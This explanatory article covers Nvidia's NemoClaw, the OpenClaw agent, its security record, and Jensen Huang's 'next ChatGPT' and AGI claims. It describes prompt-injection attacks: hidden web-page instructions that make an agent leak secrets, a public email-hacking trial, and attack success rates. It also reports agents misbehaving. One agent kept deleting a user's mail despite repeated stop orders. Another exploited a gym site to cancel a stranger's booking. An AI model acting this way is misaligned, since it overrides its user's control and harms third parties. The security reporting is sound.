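# Nvidia's NemoClaw and Jensen Huang's claims about OpenClaw and AGI in 2026

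## What is OpenClaw, and why did companies hesitate to use it?

NemoClaw is a free software package from the chip company Nvidia for running OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, under security controls. Nvidia released it on 16 March 2026. The next day its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called OpenClaw "definitely the next ChatGPT", and in the Lex Fridman podcast of 23 March he said "I think we've achieved AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, broadly means AI that matches the full range of human abilities, though its exact definition is disputed.

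### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of writing, that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and firms that sell access to models charge by the token. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. On its own, a language model only returns text, so if it drafts an email, somebody still has to send it.

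An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as files, a browser or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and a memory and runs the loop in which the model acts. OpenClaw is a harness with no model of its own, so users connect one from OpenAI, Anthropic or another supplier, or run one locally. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer or a rented server and receives instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar chat apps. Users can add abilities by installing skills, which are add-ons of instructions or code. Many skills come from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

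People soon began using OpenClaw for everyday tasks. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions sending emails, managing calendars, and booking and checking into flights. Imitations followed within weeks, and the industry began calling all such agents "claws". Programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes claws as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and can follow direct instructions and schedule tasks for later.

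### One task, from message to action

When a user sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to clear an inbox, the gateway, a process on the user's machine, receives the message and checks that the sender has permission to give orders. (NemoClaw has a separate component of the same name.) OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the cycle that follows as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence.

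Context assembly means gathering the text the model needs: the new message, the earlier conversation, and descriptions of the available skills and tools. The harness sends all of this to the model. The model cannot open a mailbox, so it outputs a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the twenty newest emails. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model outputs its next request, perhaps to archive six newsletters. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an ordinary reply, which the harness sends back to WhatsApp. A transcript stays on disk so the conversation can continue later. Every turn uses tokens, and a long job can take many turns.

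In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw almost exactly this task. Yue told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until told to. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded what the model could take in at once. The harness shortened the earlier part of the conversation, a step called compaction, and dropped the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting old mail in bulk. In the screenshot that Willison reproduces, Yue orders it to stop three times in three minutes while the commands keep running. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

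The safeguard was a sentence in the model's context, and it stopped working once that sentence was gone. No attacker was involved, and no component had malfunctioned in the usual sense.

### Where OpenClaw came from and who runs it

Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Austria who had spent 13 years on his own company, began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. He first built it to relay WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its names through the project's version history: Warelay on 24 November, Clawdis on 3 December, Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Clawdbot became Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers objected that the name resembled Claude, the name of the company's models. Moltbot referred to lobsters shedding their shells, but Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog, when he announced the final name, that it "never quite rolled off the tongue".

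By then the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share code. A star is a bookmark, so it measures attention rather than use. By 15 February, less than three months after the first code appeared, the project had 196,000 stars and about 600 contributors.

That same day, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote on his personal site, steipete.me, that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but did not want to run one, and that he next aimed to build an agent "even my mum can use". The project would pass to a foundation and stay open source. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that the company would continue to support the project.

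The foundation took some months to appear. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, described a project still run by volunteers, who had to choose whether to keep it an experiment for hackers or make it a tool that companies could rely on. In July 2026 the project announced that the OpenClaw Foundation was a registered American non-profit with its first full-time staff. Vincent Koc became chief architect and still held that post in late November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

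Steinberger kept the final say. According to the foundation's announcement on OpenClaw's site, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on shared improvements. OpenAI is a major donor to the foundation, the University of Michigan is the largest, and Nvidia is listed among the partners. The foundation says it wants to be neutral ground for every model and laboratory, which is harder to believe when the person making the decisions works for one of those laboratories. The licence offers some protection because anyone may copy the code and develop it separately.

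### Why the design is risky in a company

An assistant that clears an inbox needs the password or access key to that inbox, and OpenClaw keeps such credentials on the machine where it runs. Its May 2026 security guide lists where OpenClaw stores WhatsApp logins, Telegram and Slack tokens, and keys for the model suppliers. Transcripts of past sessions are stored on the same disk, and any program that can read the disk can read them.

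The agent also runs code. According to the same guide, OpenClaw by default executes commands on its host machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers defend as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted owner. Users could switch on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach, but it was still optional in September 2026.

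These two facts become a serious problem because the agent reads text written by strangers. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the body of an incoming email in the same form, as tokens in one context, and no mechanism reliably keeps it from treating the email as an instruction. An outsider can therefore plant instructions in something the agent reads and get the agent to follow them, without needing access to the chat app. This is called prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a user who asks the agent to research a topic and write a set of social media posts about it. One of the web pages in the search results contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, reading secrets from the machine and publishing them in the posts.

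Such an agent also runs continuously, handling messages at night. It can create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends, so a successful injection may continue to work unsupervised long after the malicious email is gone.

OpenClaw is designed for one trusted owner, which creates a further difficulty for companies because they have many users. According to the guide, if everyone in a company's Slack can message the same agent, any of them can steer how it uses its permissions, and one person's message can cause it to reveal another person's files. The maintainers recommend separate installations for people who do not trust each other, ideally on separate machines. They also write that "there is no 'perfectly secure' setup". These warnings were sufficient grounds for a security department to reject OpenClaw, even if it trusted the project.

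The best evidence that OpenClaw can resist prompt injection comes from a public trial. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or claiming an emergency, but the agent never revealed the secrets. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist such attacks, and its instructions included only a short list of prohibitions. Irarrázaval came away less worried about prompt injection, but suspected that a weaker model would have done worse. The agent was also told not to reply to emails, so attackers learned little about which approaches had come close. They could learn more from a company's agent, which has to answer email.

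The September 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a contest with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. *Prompt injection* also cites a success rate of more than 80% against state-of-the-art defences for attackers who adapted their methods to the target. Even a low rate matters for an agent that reads constantly, because attackers get many attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 hostile messages would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

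OpenClaw agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. In August 2026 Willison quoted an agent that had found that an Australian gym's booking site let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. The agent tested the flaw on the first person on the waiting list, then reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. An employer whose agent did this to a customer or competitor would have to account for it.

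### The security record of early 2026

Within days of OpenClaw's rise, researchers began to find real damage and security gaps that could allow more. Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, counted more than 21,000 publicly accessible OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026. OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but many owners had evidently put it on an open network address. A reachable gateway still normally requires an access token, so the installations Censys counted were potential targets and had not necessarily been broken into.

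The marketplace, ClawHub, was a worse problem because attacks had already happened there. Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported at the start of February that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign that used the skills' setup instructions to get users to install a supposed prerequisite, which stole passwords and other data. Skills are well suited to this kind of attack because users expect to follow setup steps and the agent may have permission to carry them out.

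Even some experts who were enthusiastic about claws were wary of OpenClaw. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, bought a small computer in February to experiment with claws and called them an exciting new layer of software. But in a post that Willison quotes, he said he was "a bit sus'd to run OpenClaw specifically".

The maintainers made 34 security changes in the January release that introduced the name OpenClaw, and more throughout the year. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* recounts that users complained when the team tightened the limits on which files the agent could touch, but loosening those limits risked incidents. New versions also came out faster than most companies can review new software. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 releases in the 230 days before the summer's big update, or about one every two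 days.

That update, OpenClaw 2.0, came out on 30 August 2026. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) lists stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, better handling of secrets, and auditing among the additions. These are largely the controls whose absence had troubled companies in the spring. By November, OpenClaw's *Security* guide described the defaults as conservative. Most chat channels now answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent will process any of that sender's messages. The guide still assumes one circle of trust for each gateway.

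### Nvidia, Huang and the dates that matter

In March 2026 most of those improvements were still months away, and Nvidia offered its own answer. Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and has led it ever since. Nvidia designs graphics processors, which were first made for video games but also suit the arithmetic of AI, and most large models train and run on them. It also sells networking equipment and complete systems for data centres, and gives away software and models that work well on its hardware. Nvidia has an interest in the spread of agents because an agent that works around the clock uses far more tokens than a person typing questions, and producing more tokens requires more chips.

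The main events came in this order:

- **16 March 2026:** Nvidia releases NemoClaw at GTC, its developer conference.
- **17 March 2026:** Huang tells the broadcaster CNBC that OpenClaw is "definitely the next ChatGPT".
- **23 March 2026:** In the Lex Fridman podcast, Huang says "I think we've achieved AGI".
- **6 September 2026:** Huang declares for a second time that AGI has arrived.

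## Was Huang right to call OpenClaw "the next ChatGPT"?

Nvidia built NemoClaw on the premise that OpenClaw was important enough to secure, and Huang described that importance in very strong terms. Whether he was right depends on what "the next ChatGPT" means. If it means that OpenClaw would reach as many people as ChatGPT, he was wrong by a wide margin as of December 2026. If it means that OpenClaw would change what people expect an AI to do, he has a good case, at least within the technology industry. If it means that OpenClaw would remain the leading product of its kind, the evidence is limited and some of it suggests otherwise.

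### What Huang said, from March to October 2026

Huang was praising OpenClaw before NemoClaw came out. According to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026), he called it "probably the single most important release of software, you know, probably ever" in early March 2026 and said that Nvidia had it running throughout the company.

Huang featured OpenClaw prominently in his GTC keynote in San Jose on 16 March. In the transcript from NVIDIA (2026), he calls it "the most popular open source project in the history of humanity" and says that in a few weeks it exceeded what Linux did in 30 years. He grouped it with open technologies that whole industries had built on: Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers; HTML, the language of web pages; and Kubernetes, which runs programs across the many machines of a data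 centre. He said that each had arrived at exactly the right time and that every company had needed a strategy for it.

Huang therefore told chief executives that "every company now needs to have an OpenClaw strategy", as The Next Platform quotes him. NVIDIA's transcript garbles the project's name but includes the phrase he added immediately afterwards, "an agentic system strategy". On that wording, a company that adopted a different agent would also be following his advice.

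Huang made the ChatGPT comparison the next day, 17 March, on *Mad Money*, the CNBC programme of the stock-market commentator Jim Cramer. Cramer raised it first (CNBC, 2026). He recalled that Huang had told him one November that ChatGPT would be big, and that by January it was, then suggested that OpenClaw "could be the next thing". Huang replied, "This is definitely the next ChatGPT." When Cramer later asked why Nvidia's share price was stuck at 183 dollars, Huang again mentioned OpenClaw, calling it "as big of a deal as ChatGPT, no doubt". The phrase began as a quick answer to a leading question, but Huang stood by it and used it to persuade investors that Nvidia's market was growing.

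Cramer also asked whether an agent could build an artificial heart. Huang proposed starting with something mundane, such as designing a kitchen. In his example, the user gives the agent pictures of their current kitchen and one they would love to have. The agent learns how kitchen design works, reads manuals, uses 3-D tools, chooses furniture and produces a design. It then compares the design with the second picture and tries again if the result is worse. Soon afterwards, Huang said that "every carpenter could now be an architect", and that every plumber would become one.

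A picture shows the agent how the kitchen should look, but not whether a wall can safely come down or where the drains must run, and somebody has to take responsibility for those decisions. A carpenter or plumber can often judge them, which is the best reason to think that a tradesperson with an agent could take on some work that used to need an architect. But the example doesn't depend on OpenClaw, since any harness with a browser, access to files and a capable model could attempt the same task.

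Huang made the comparison most carefully on the Lex Fridman podcast of 23 March, where he also made his AGI remark. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said that "OpenClaw did for agentic systems what ChatGPT did for generative systems". He was describing OpenClaw's effect on a field, not predicting how many people would use it.

In the summer Huang spoke more about agents in general. *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'* (James, 2026) reports that at the Computex trade fair in June he tied the cloud, the PC, the car and the humanoid robot to a single agent design. In July he told Harrison Chase, founder of the agent-software company LangChain, that agents are tools and people should not treat them as humanlike beings. *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings* (Liang, 2026) adds that he credited the latest wave of agents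 to better models, open ecosystems and stronger engineering, which spreads the credit beyond one project.

Huang spoke about OpenClaw again in October. Moore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics*, reports his praise along with a call for controls. The Chinese news site DoNews says he was speaking at a "Build a Claw" event in London, but its item is machine-written and should be read with some caution. According to DoNews, Huang called OpenClaw the first truly trustworthy agent harness and said that it lets a language model drive a robot's joints, wheels and arms. He added that a robot making an omelette should have access to the frying pan but not to a chainsaw.

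"Trustworthy" is a strong word for software whose maintainers warn that no setup is perfectly secure. The omelette example suggests that Huang meant trust that comes from limiting what the agent can reach. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in focus*, also connects the remarks with "behavioral drift", an autonomous system's tendency to move away from its intended behaviour.

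### The argument about the digital worker

Huang gave his reasons to Fridman about 32 minutes into the podcast. Fridman had said that Nvidia must have designed its newest computers for agents before OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex appeared, the last two being coding agents. He asked whether Nvidia had learned to do this from industry rumors. Huang said no, and that one could reason it out over a glass of whiskey.

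Huang began with what a language model needs to become a digital worker. It needs access to files, because they contain the facts of the job. It has to be able to do research, because it doesn't know everything and nobody wants to wait until it does before using it. To help a particular person, it also has to use that person's tools. Huang directed this last point at people who say AI will make ordinary software unnecessary, an idea he called ridiculous.

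He then imagined the most amazing agent of the next ten years, a humanoid robot that comes into his house. Its hand might turn into a hammer or a scalpel, depending on the job, and it might boil water by beaming microwaves out of its fingers, though it would more probably use the microwave oven. If it didn't know how, it could find the manual on the internet, read it and instantly become an expert. Huang said this described "almost all of the properties of OpenClaw", which uses tools, reads files, does research, and takes in and sends out information. He concluded, "I think we've just reinvented the computer."

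Huang had given some of the missing reasoning for that conclusion in his keynote. He said OpenClaw manages resources, accesses file systems and language models, runs jobs on a schedule, breaks a problem into steps, starts other agents to help and communicates with its user. He noted that engineers describe an operating system in the same terms. He therefore called OpenClaw "essentially the operating system of agentic computers" and said it made personal agents possible as Windows had made personal computers possible.

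Most of this supports a claim about agents in general. A worker does need files, research and tools, but Claude Code already had all of them in 2025. Huang told Fridman that he had shown the same scheme at GTC two years earlier, and that it exactly matched the OpenClaw of 2026. That is good evidence of his foresight, but the scheme cannot be what sets OpenClaw apart, because he drew it before OpenClaw existed.

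The microwave example is convincing for household appliances, which a robot could not easily make. Software is different, because an agent that needs to rename a thousand files can write a small program to do it in seconds. Agents need tools, but they may not always need the ones people have already bought.

The description of OpenClaw as a reinvented computer is partly figurative, because it runs on top of an ordinary operating system that still manages the memory and the disk. OpenClaw does change how people give a computer work, since they can send a one-sentence request from a phone and get the result later. That is a large change, and it applies to every agent of this kind.

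Huang made two other points about OpenClaw specifically. He said that even after models such as Claude and GPT had become capable enough, somebody still had to create an open-source project robust and complete enough for everyone to use. When Fridman asked why OpenClaw had drawn more attention than Claude Code or Codex, Huang answered, "Because consumers could reach it." Fridman thought that memes and Steinberger's personality had also helped, and Huang agreed.

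"Robust" is hard to justify given OpenClaw's security record in early 2026. "Complete" is fairer, because OpenClaw combined chat apps, memory, schedules and skills in one free package. The remark about consumers is the strongest part of Huang's case, because it matches what happened with ChatGPT. Developers had already been using similar models for some time when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI reached the public by putting one behind a text box that anybody could use. OpenClaw similarly put an agent into apps that people already had open all day.

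### Did OpenClaw reach as many people?

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, the year after its launch, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

OpenClaw has no comparable figure, since people run it on their own machines. The *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, a web page with little sourcing of its own, lists the number of installations as not public and offers "500K+ instances" as the best substitute. Download counts are easier to find. The Openclaw Newsletter reported 1.2 million weekly downloads in February 2026 from npm, the main public store for JavaScript software. The highest figure, 4.7 million downloads in a single week, comes from ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded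 It* (2026), an automated summary from August.

The headline wrongly treats downloads as a count of people. Every update counts as another download, and so does every automated test that fetches a fresh copy. In the first half of the year, when a new version appeared about every two days, one machine that installed them all would have added three or four downloads a week. Weekly downloads can also undercount users, because someone who installed OpenClaw in March and never updated it adds nothing to a later week's total.

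Even on a generous reading, OpenClaw is far behind ChatGPT. If each of the 4.7 million downloads in its best reported week had been a different person, they would amount to less than 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2023 and about 0.4% of OpenAI's in September 2026. OpenClaw would need 21 active users for every download that week to match the 2023 figure. The gap isn't only due to age, since OpenClaw turned one in November 2026 and ChatGPT had reached 100 million weekly users at about the same age.

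A user count understates how much work an agent does. On one day in May 2026, OpenClaw was the second-largest app on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from many programs to many suppliers' models. It had used 6.95 trillion tokens through the service since January. That averages roughly 14 million tokens for each of half a million installations, or as much text as a hundred novels. Much of this is the same text sent again at every turn, but the figure also leaves out the many owners who connect directly to a supplier. For a company that sells chips, such heavy use matters as much as the number of users, which helps explain why OpenClaw looked so large to Huang.

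ChatGPT reached more people because it was easier to start using. A newcomer only had to open a web page. Huang told Cramer that an agent took "one line of code", but the user also needed a computer or rented server to leave running, an account with a model supplier and some confidence that the agent would not leak their passwords. The maintainers evidently thought that setup had been too hard. The August update began as an attempt to simplify it, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists the new installation process first among the changes.

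### Was it the most popular open-source project in history?

Huang's claim about popularity refers to GitHub stars. OpenClaw had more than 250,000 by the time of GTC. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Embraces Red-Hot Agentic AI Tool OpenClaw* notes that this was more than Linux had. OpenClaw had also passed React, a library for building web pages. The Next Platform calls it the most starred "non-aggregator software project". The qualifier excludes collections of links, some of which are among the most starred pages on GitHub but contain little software.

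Stars are only bookmarks, and they are only loosely related to other measures of popularity. The February issue of the Openclaw Newsletter lists four figures, none of which is a count of users: 226,887 stars, 43,412 forks (copies people make to change the code), 1.2 million weekly downloads from npm, and just 3,284 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, a popular installer for Macs.

GitHub stars are an especially poor measure for Linux. Linux dates from 1991 and GitHub from 2008, so Linux could not have spent 30 years collecting them. Its developers work mostly by email, and its GitHub page is a copy. Linux also runs on the servers that host many OpenClaw agents and on every Android phone, whose owners use it whether or not they have heard of GitHub.

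The star counts do support the narrower claim that hardly any software project had attracted so much attention from programmers so quickly. On CNBC, Huang went further and called OpenClaw the largest and "most successful" open-source project, which no figure from 2026 comes close to establishing.

### Did it change what people expect of AI?

This reading fits Huang's words to Fridman better, and the evidence for it is much better. ChatGPT led people to expect that a computer could answer questions in good prose, and OpenClaw encouraged them to expect that it would also carry out tasks and monitor things afterwards.

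Some of the most persuasive testimony for Huang's claim comes from Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, who was the only one of about 70 analysts covering Nvidia to recommend selling the shares, partly because he saw no consumer use for AI. In *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026), he describes trying OpenClaw on a newly bought Mac Mini. He wanted an agent to tell him which of the ten or so emails he dreads reading each week meant collecting his children early or dressing them up for picture day. He found the software "janky" and "incredibly insecure", his machine was only half working, and he did not change his rating on the shares. But he said he finally understood the excitement, and that Huang had "nailed it" in describing OpenClaw as an operating system.

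The same article describes Gavriel Cohen, an Israeli developer who wrote NanoClaw, a variant of OpenClaw. Cohen's wife discovered that her agent could track the price of baby strollers and message her on WhatsApp when it found a good deal. Cohen said people might otherwise pay $10 a month for such a service. These errands are small, but people with no interest in software can immediately see their use, as they could with ChatGPT's early poems and homework answers.

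AI companies reacted too. OpenAI hired Steinberger, and Altman said he expected personal agents to quickly become "core to our product offerings". Anthropic released similar features, including a tool called channels. Others only wanted to be associated with the name. The founder of AI.com, who had paid $70 million for the domain, advertised the site as the first easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware, a product that exists mainly in its announcements, but still found it remarkable that an open-source project had attracted so much hype so soon.

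One reason not to give OpenClaw all the credit is that programmers had already changed their expectations in 2025, largely because of Claude Code. Huang acknowledged this in his keynote, where he traced the history of AI from ChatGPT through reasoning models to Claude Code and credited Claude Code and OpenClaw together with having "sparked the agent inflection point". Another is that the large laboratories were already moving towards agents. OpenClaw probably brought the change forward and made it visible to outsiders, but something like it would have come without Steinberger. The same could be said of ChatGPT, which people still consider important.

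The usage figures also show that the change has not reached most of the public, and most people who use ChatGPT have still never run an agent like OpenClaw. In March, a speaker in a TechCrunch discussion excerpted in Briefly's *Do you want to build a robot snowman?* called Huang's line about an OpenClaw strategy "a very grand statement that's meant to be attention grabbing". The speaker wondered whether in a year it would look prescient or everyone would be asking "Open what?" Nearly nine months later, the project had a foundation, a large new version and Huang's continued praise, so it looks unlikely to be forgotten entirely.

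### The craze in China

Enthusiasm was greatest in China, where people called installing OpenClaw "raising a lobster". On 11 March 2026, five days before the GTC keynote, an AFP photographer found people queuing at the Beijing headquarters of Baidu, the Chinese search company, to have OpenClaw put on their laptops. According to a video Huang played during the keynote, hundreds more queued in Shenzhen. The queues are the best evidence that interest had spread beyond programmers. They also suggest that many of those queuing could not, or did not want to, install OpenClaw themselves.

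Shares in the Chinese model developers MiniMax and Zhipu rose by more than 19% in Hong Kong on Wednesday 18 March, after the CNBC interview, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Touts OpenClaw As 'Definitely' The Next ChatGPT*. Parameter reports smaller gains of 14% for MiniMax and 11% for Zhipu, possibly because the two outlets took their figures at different times of day. Nvidia's own shares were down about a quarter of a percent when Parameter wrote.

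A plausible reason the Chinese companies gained more than Nvidia is that owners of always-on agents have a strong incentive to find a cheap model, and Chinese laboratories offered some of the cheapest. One day's trading shows only what investors hoped for, and other news may have contributed. But it indicates that investors were thinking less about OpenClaw, which nobody can buy shares in, than about whose models it would run on.

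### Does OpenClaw make models interchangeable?

OpenClaw has no model of its own, so an owner can switch model suppliers and keep the same agent, chat apps and memory. In March this led several commentators to argue that models were becoming a commodity, with suppliers so interchangeable that buyers choose mainly on price. If they were right, OpenAI and Anthropic had a serious problem. According to Vanian, investors then valued the two companies at more than $1 trillion together, largely because of their models.

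David Hendrickson, who runs the consulting firm GenerAIte Solutions, told Vanian that developers were choosing Chinese models for OpenClaw because they were good enough and cheaper to run. He suspected this was the "black swan moment" most big AI companies had feared. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, saw attention moving from the models to the software around them. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, compared the model to an engine and the agent framework to the car.

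Owners have used their freedom to choose a model. OpenRouter's figures from May show that people had run OpenClaw with 390 different models. That count doesn't measure how much each one was used, so a handful may have done nearly all of the work.

The objection is that models can be interchangeable without being equally good. Jerry Chen of Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, told Vanian that the leading companies' models were still more powerful than the freely downloadable ones. Chen has money at stake, but Huang supported his main point by telling Fridman that OpenClaw could not have happened until Claude and GPT reached a certain level. Security is another reason to choose a model carefully. In the contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites, hidden instructions succeeded 17 times as often against one leading model as against another. An owner who switches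 models to save money may end up with an agent that is easier for strangers to take over.

Model companies can also set the terms on which outside harnesses use their products. The *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers use flat-rate subscriptions with outside tools such as OpenClaw and required them to pay by the token. The brief mentions reports of costs rising up to 50-fold for heavy users, but its own example, a $200 subscription compared with $1,000 or more of metered use, is closer to five-fold. Owners could switch to another supplier, as the argument predicts. But those who needed Claude for difficult work had to pay the higher price, which a commodity supplier could hardly have made them do.

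For sorting newsletters or watching the price of a stroller, many models are good enough, so buyers will choose on price. For long or risky jobs, the differences between models still matter. Huang would like buyers to favour open models. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (Ingham, 2026) reports that in October he urged Britain to adopt them and not to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for critical work. Nvidia stands to gain either way, because its chips run both open and closed models.

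### Will OpenClaw keep its lead?

If models did become interchangeable, the value might pass to the harness, but a harness is easier to copy than a model. Training a leading model requires very expensive computing power, while Cohen wrote the first version of NanoClaw in days with the help of Claude Code. He had wanted to use OpenClaw in his marketing agency but gave up the idea when it mixed up two WhatsApp groups. He feared it might tell colleagues about private matters, such as taking his daughter to ballet. By March he and his brother had closed the agency, founded a company around NanoClaw and partnered with Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another.

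Better-known competitors followed, including Hermes Agent, which is also open source. OpenClaw's maintainers take it seriously enough to compare the two agents in the documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), among the pages on why someone should choose OpenClaw. The large laboratories are more dangerous rivals because they already have the customers. OpenAI can offer a personal agent to more than a billion people without requiring them to install anything, and it employs OpenClaw's inventor.

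Earlier in the same podcast, Huang told Fridman how he thinks such contests end. "Install base defines an architecture", he said, meaning that developers write software for whatever most people already have. His example was x86, the chip design in most PCs, which engineers criticised for decades while more elegant designs failed. Nvidia had acted on this theory by putting CUDA, its system for programming graphics chips, into every gaming card it sold, which reduced its profits for years.

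By that standard OpenClaw began well, with thousands of skills and many curious developers. But developers can leave it more easily than they can leave a chip. Moving a program from one kind of processor to another can take months, whereas an OpenClaw skill is often a page of written instructions that another agent can also read. An owner can also explain to a new agent in plain English what the old one did.

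The project showed no sign of fading in the autumn. Rudolph counts 933 contributors to the August release, 569 of them new to the project, and says it contained about half of all the code changes OpenClaw had ever accepted. But OpenClaw was still trying to win over businesses in late November, when the headline of an interview with Koc, which ClawBeat carried, described him as "wooing the enterprise".

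Chen thought the interesting question was whether OpenClaw would become "the Linux of the market" or merely the first of many such systems. Linux is a more encouraging precedent for OpenClaw than ChatGPT is. Few people ever chose to install Linux on a personal computer, but it succeeded because companies built it into products with other names. OpenClaw's licence allows companies to do the same, and NemoClaw was one of the first such products from a large company.

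## What is NemoClaw, who uses it, and what does Nvidia gain?

NemoClaw began as a safer way to install OpenClaw. Users pasted one command into a terminal to install OpenClaw and OpenShell, a program that confines it, and to get access to Nvidia's Nemotron language models. By December 2026, OpenClaw was one of several agents that NemoClaw could run, and some of the largest makers of engineering software were working with NemoClaw. Nvidia gives the software away, so it has to make its money elsewhere, mainly by selling the hardware that heavily used agents need.

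### What did Nvidia release in March?

NemoClaw, which Nvidia announced on 16 March, was closer to a protective layer around OpenClaw than to a competitor. Days earlier, Ars Technica's *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026) had relayed a Wired report that Nvidia was preparing a rival. In a press briefing quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*, Kari Briski, a Nvidia vice president responsible for generative AI software, explained why such a layer was needed. People used to ask a model what, how or why, Briski said, but they tell a claw to build, create or make something. To do that, the agent has to run code, and it needs a place to do so without endangering the host machine.

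The command starts a script that does most of the setup. According to the project's GitHub page (NVIDIA, 2026), the script first installs Node.js, which OpenClaw needs to run, if the machine lacks it. A guided setup then connects a model, creates a sandbox, applies a set of rules and installs a new copy of OpenClaw inside, rather than wrapping a copy the user already has. The user must install Docker first, so the full process takes more than "one command". Even so, this is far less work than assembling the parts by hand.

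Nvidia published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The company called the release an early preview and warned that it was not ready for production. In October, Nvidia's *Platform Support and Launch Claims* still listed the project as alpha software.

### How do NemoClaw, OpenShell, Nemotron and the Agent Toolkit differ?

OpenShell provides the protection. It is a runtime, or software that another program runs inside, and it enforces rules about which files, networks, credentials and tools an agent can reach. It also works with agents other than OpenClaw, and a company can adopt it without the rest of NemoClaw.

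Nemotron is a family of language models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and run the models on suitable hardware. NemoClaw's default hosted model in October was Nemotron 3 Super, but users could choose a model from another company.

NemoClaw combines a model, a harness and OpenShell into one working system. The Agent Toolkit is Nvidia's wider collection of software for building agents, and also includes specialised software for biology, physics and 3-D simulation. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) reports that the two launched on the same day. Their names are easy to confuse because NemoClaw belongs to the toolkit and also installs parts of it.

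The term "software development kit" fits NemoClaw only loosely. Such a kit normally contains code libraries and tools that programmers use to build their own applications, but someone who installs NemoClaw gets a working assistant and may never write any code. Nvidia called NemoClaw an "open source stack" in its launch post on its developer forum. It later used "reference stack", which means a worked example of how to fit the parts together that others can copy and adapt. By December, Nvidia was calling NemoClaw "a collection of open blueprints" on its product page.

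In Nvidia's technical documentation, a "blueprint" is a versioned package that defines one agent's sandbox, rules and model settings, but in its marketing the word means a ready-made design for a kind of agent, such as one that checks chip designs. In May, Nvidia's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* carried the label "blueprint", but the text below it still said "reference stack". The December description makes NemoClaw sound more like a development kit than the original description did, because it addresses companies that want to build their own specialised agents.

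### How did NemoClaw change during 2026?

The first large change came on 1 June, when NVIDIA (2026) announced new NemoClaw blueprints and a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters (weights), of which it uses only about 55 billion for each token. It therefore needs less computation than its size suggests, although all 550 billion parameters still have to fit in memory.

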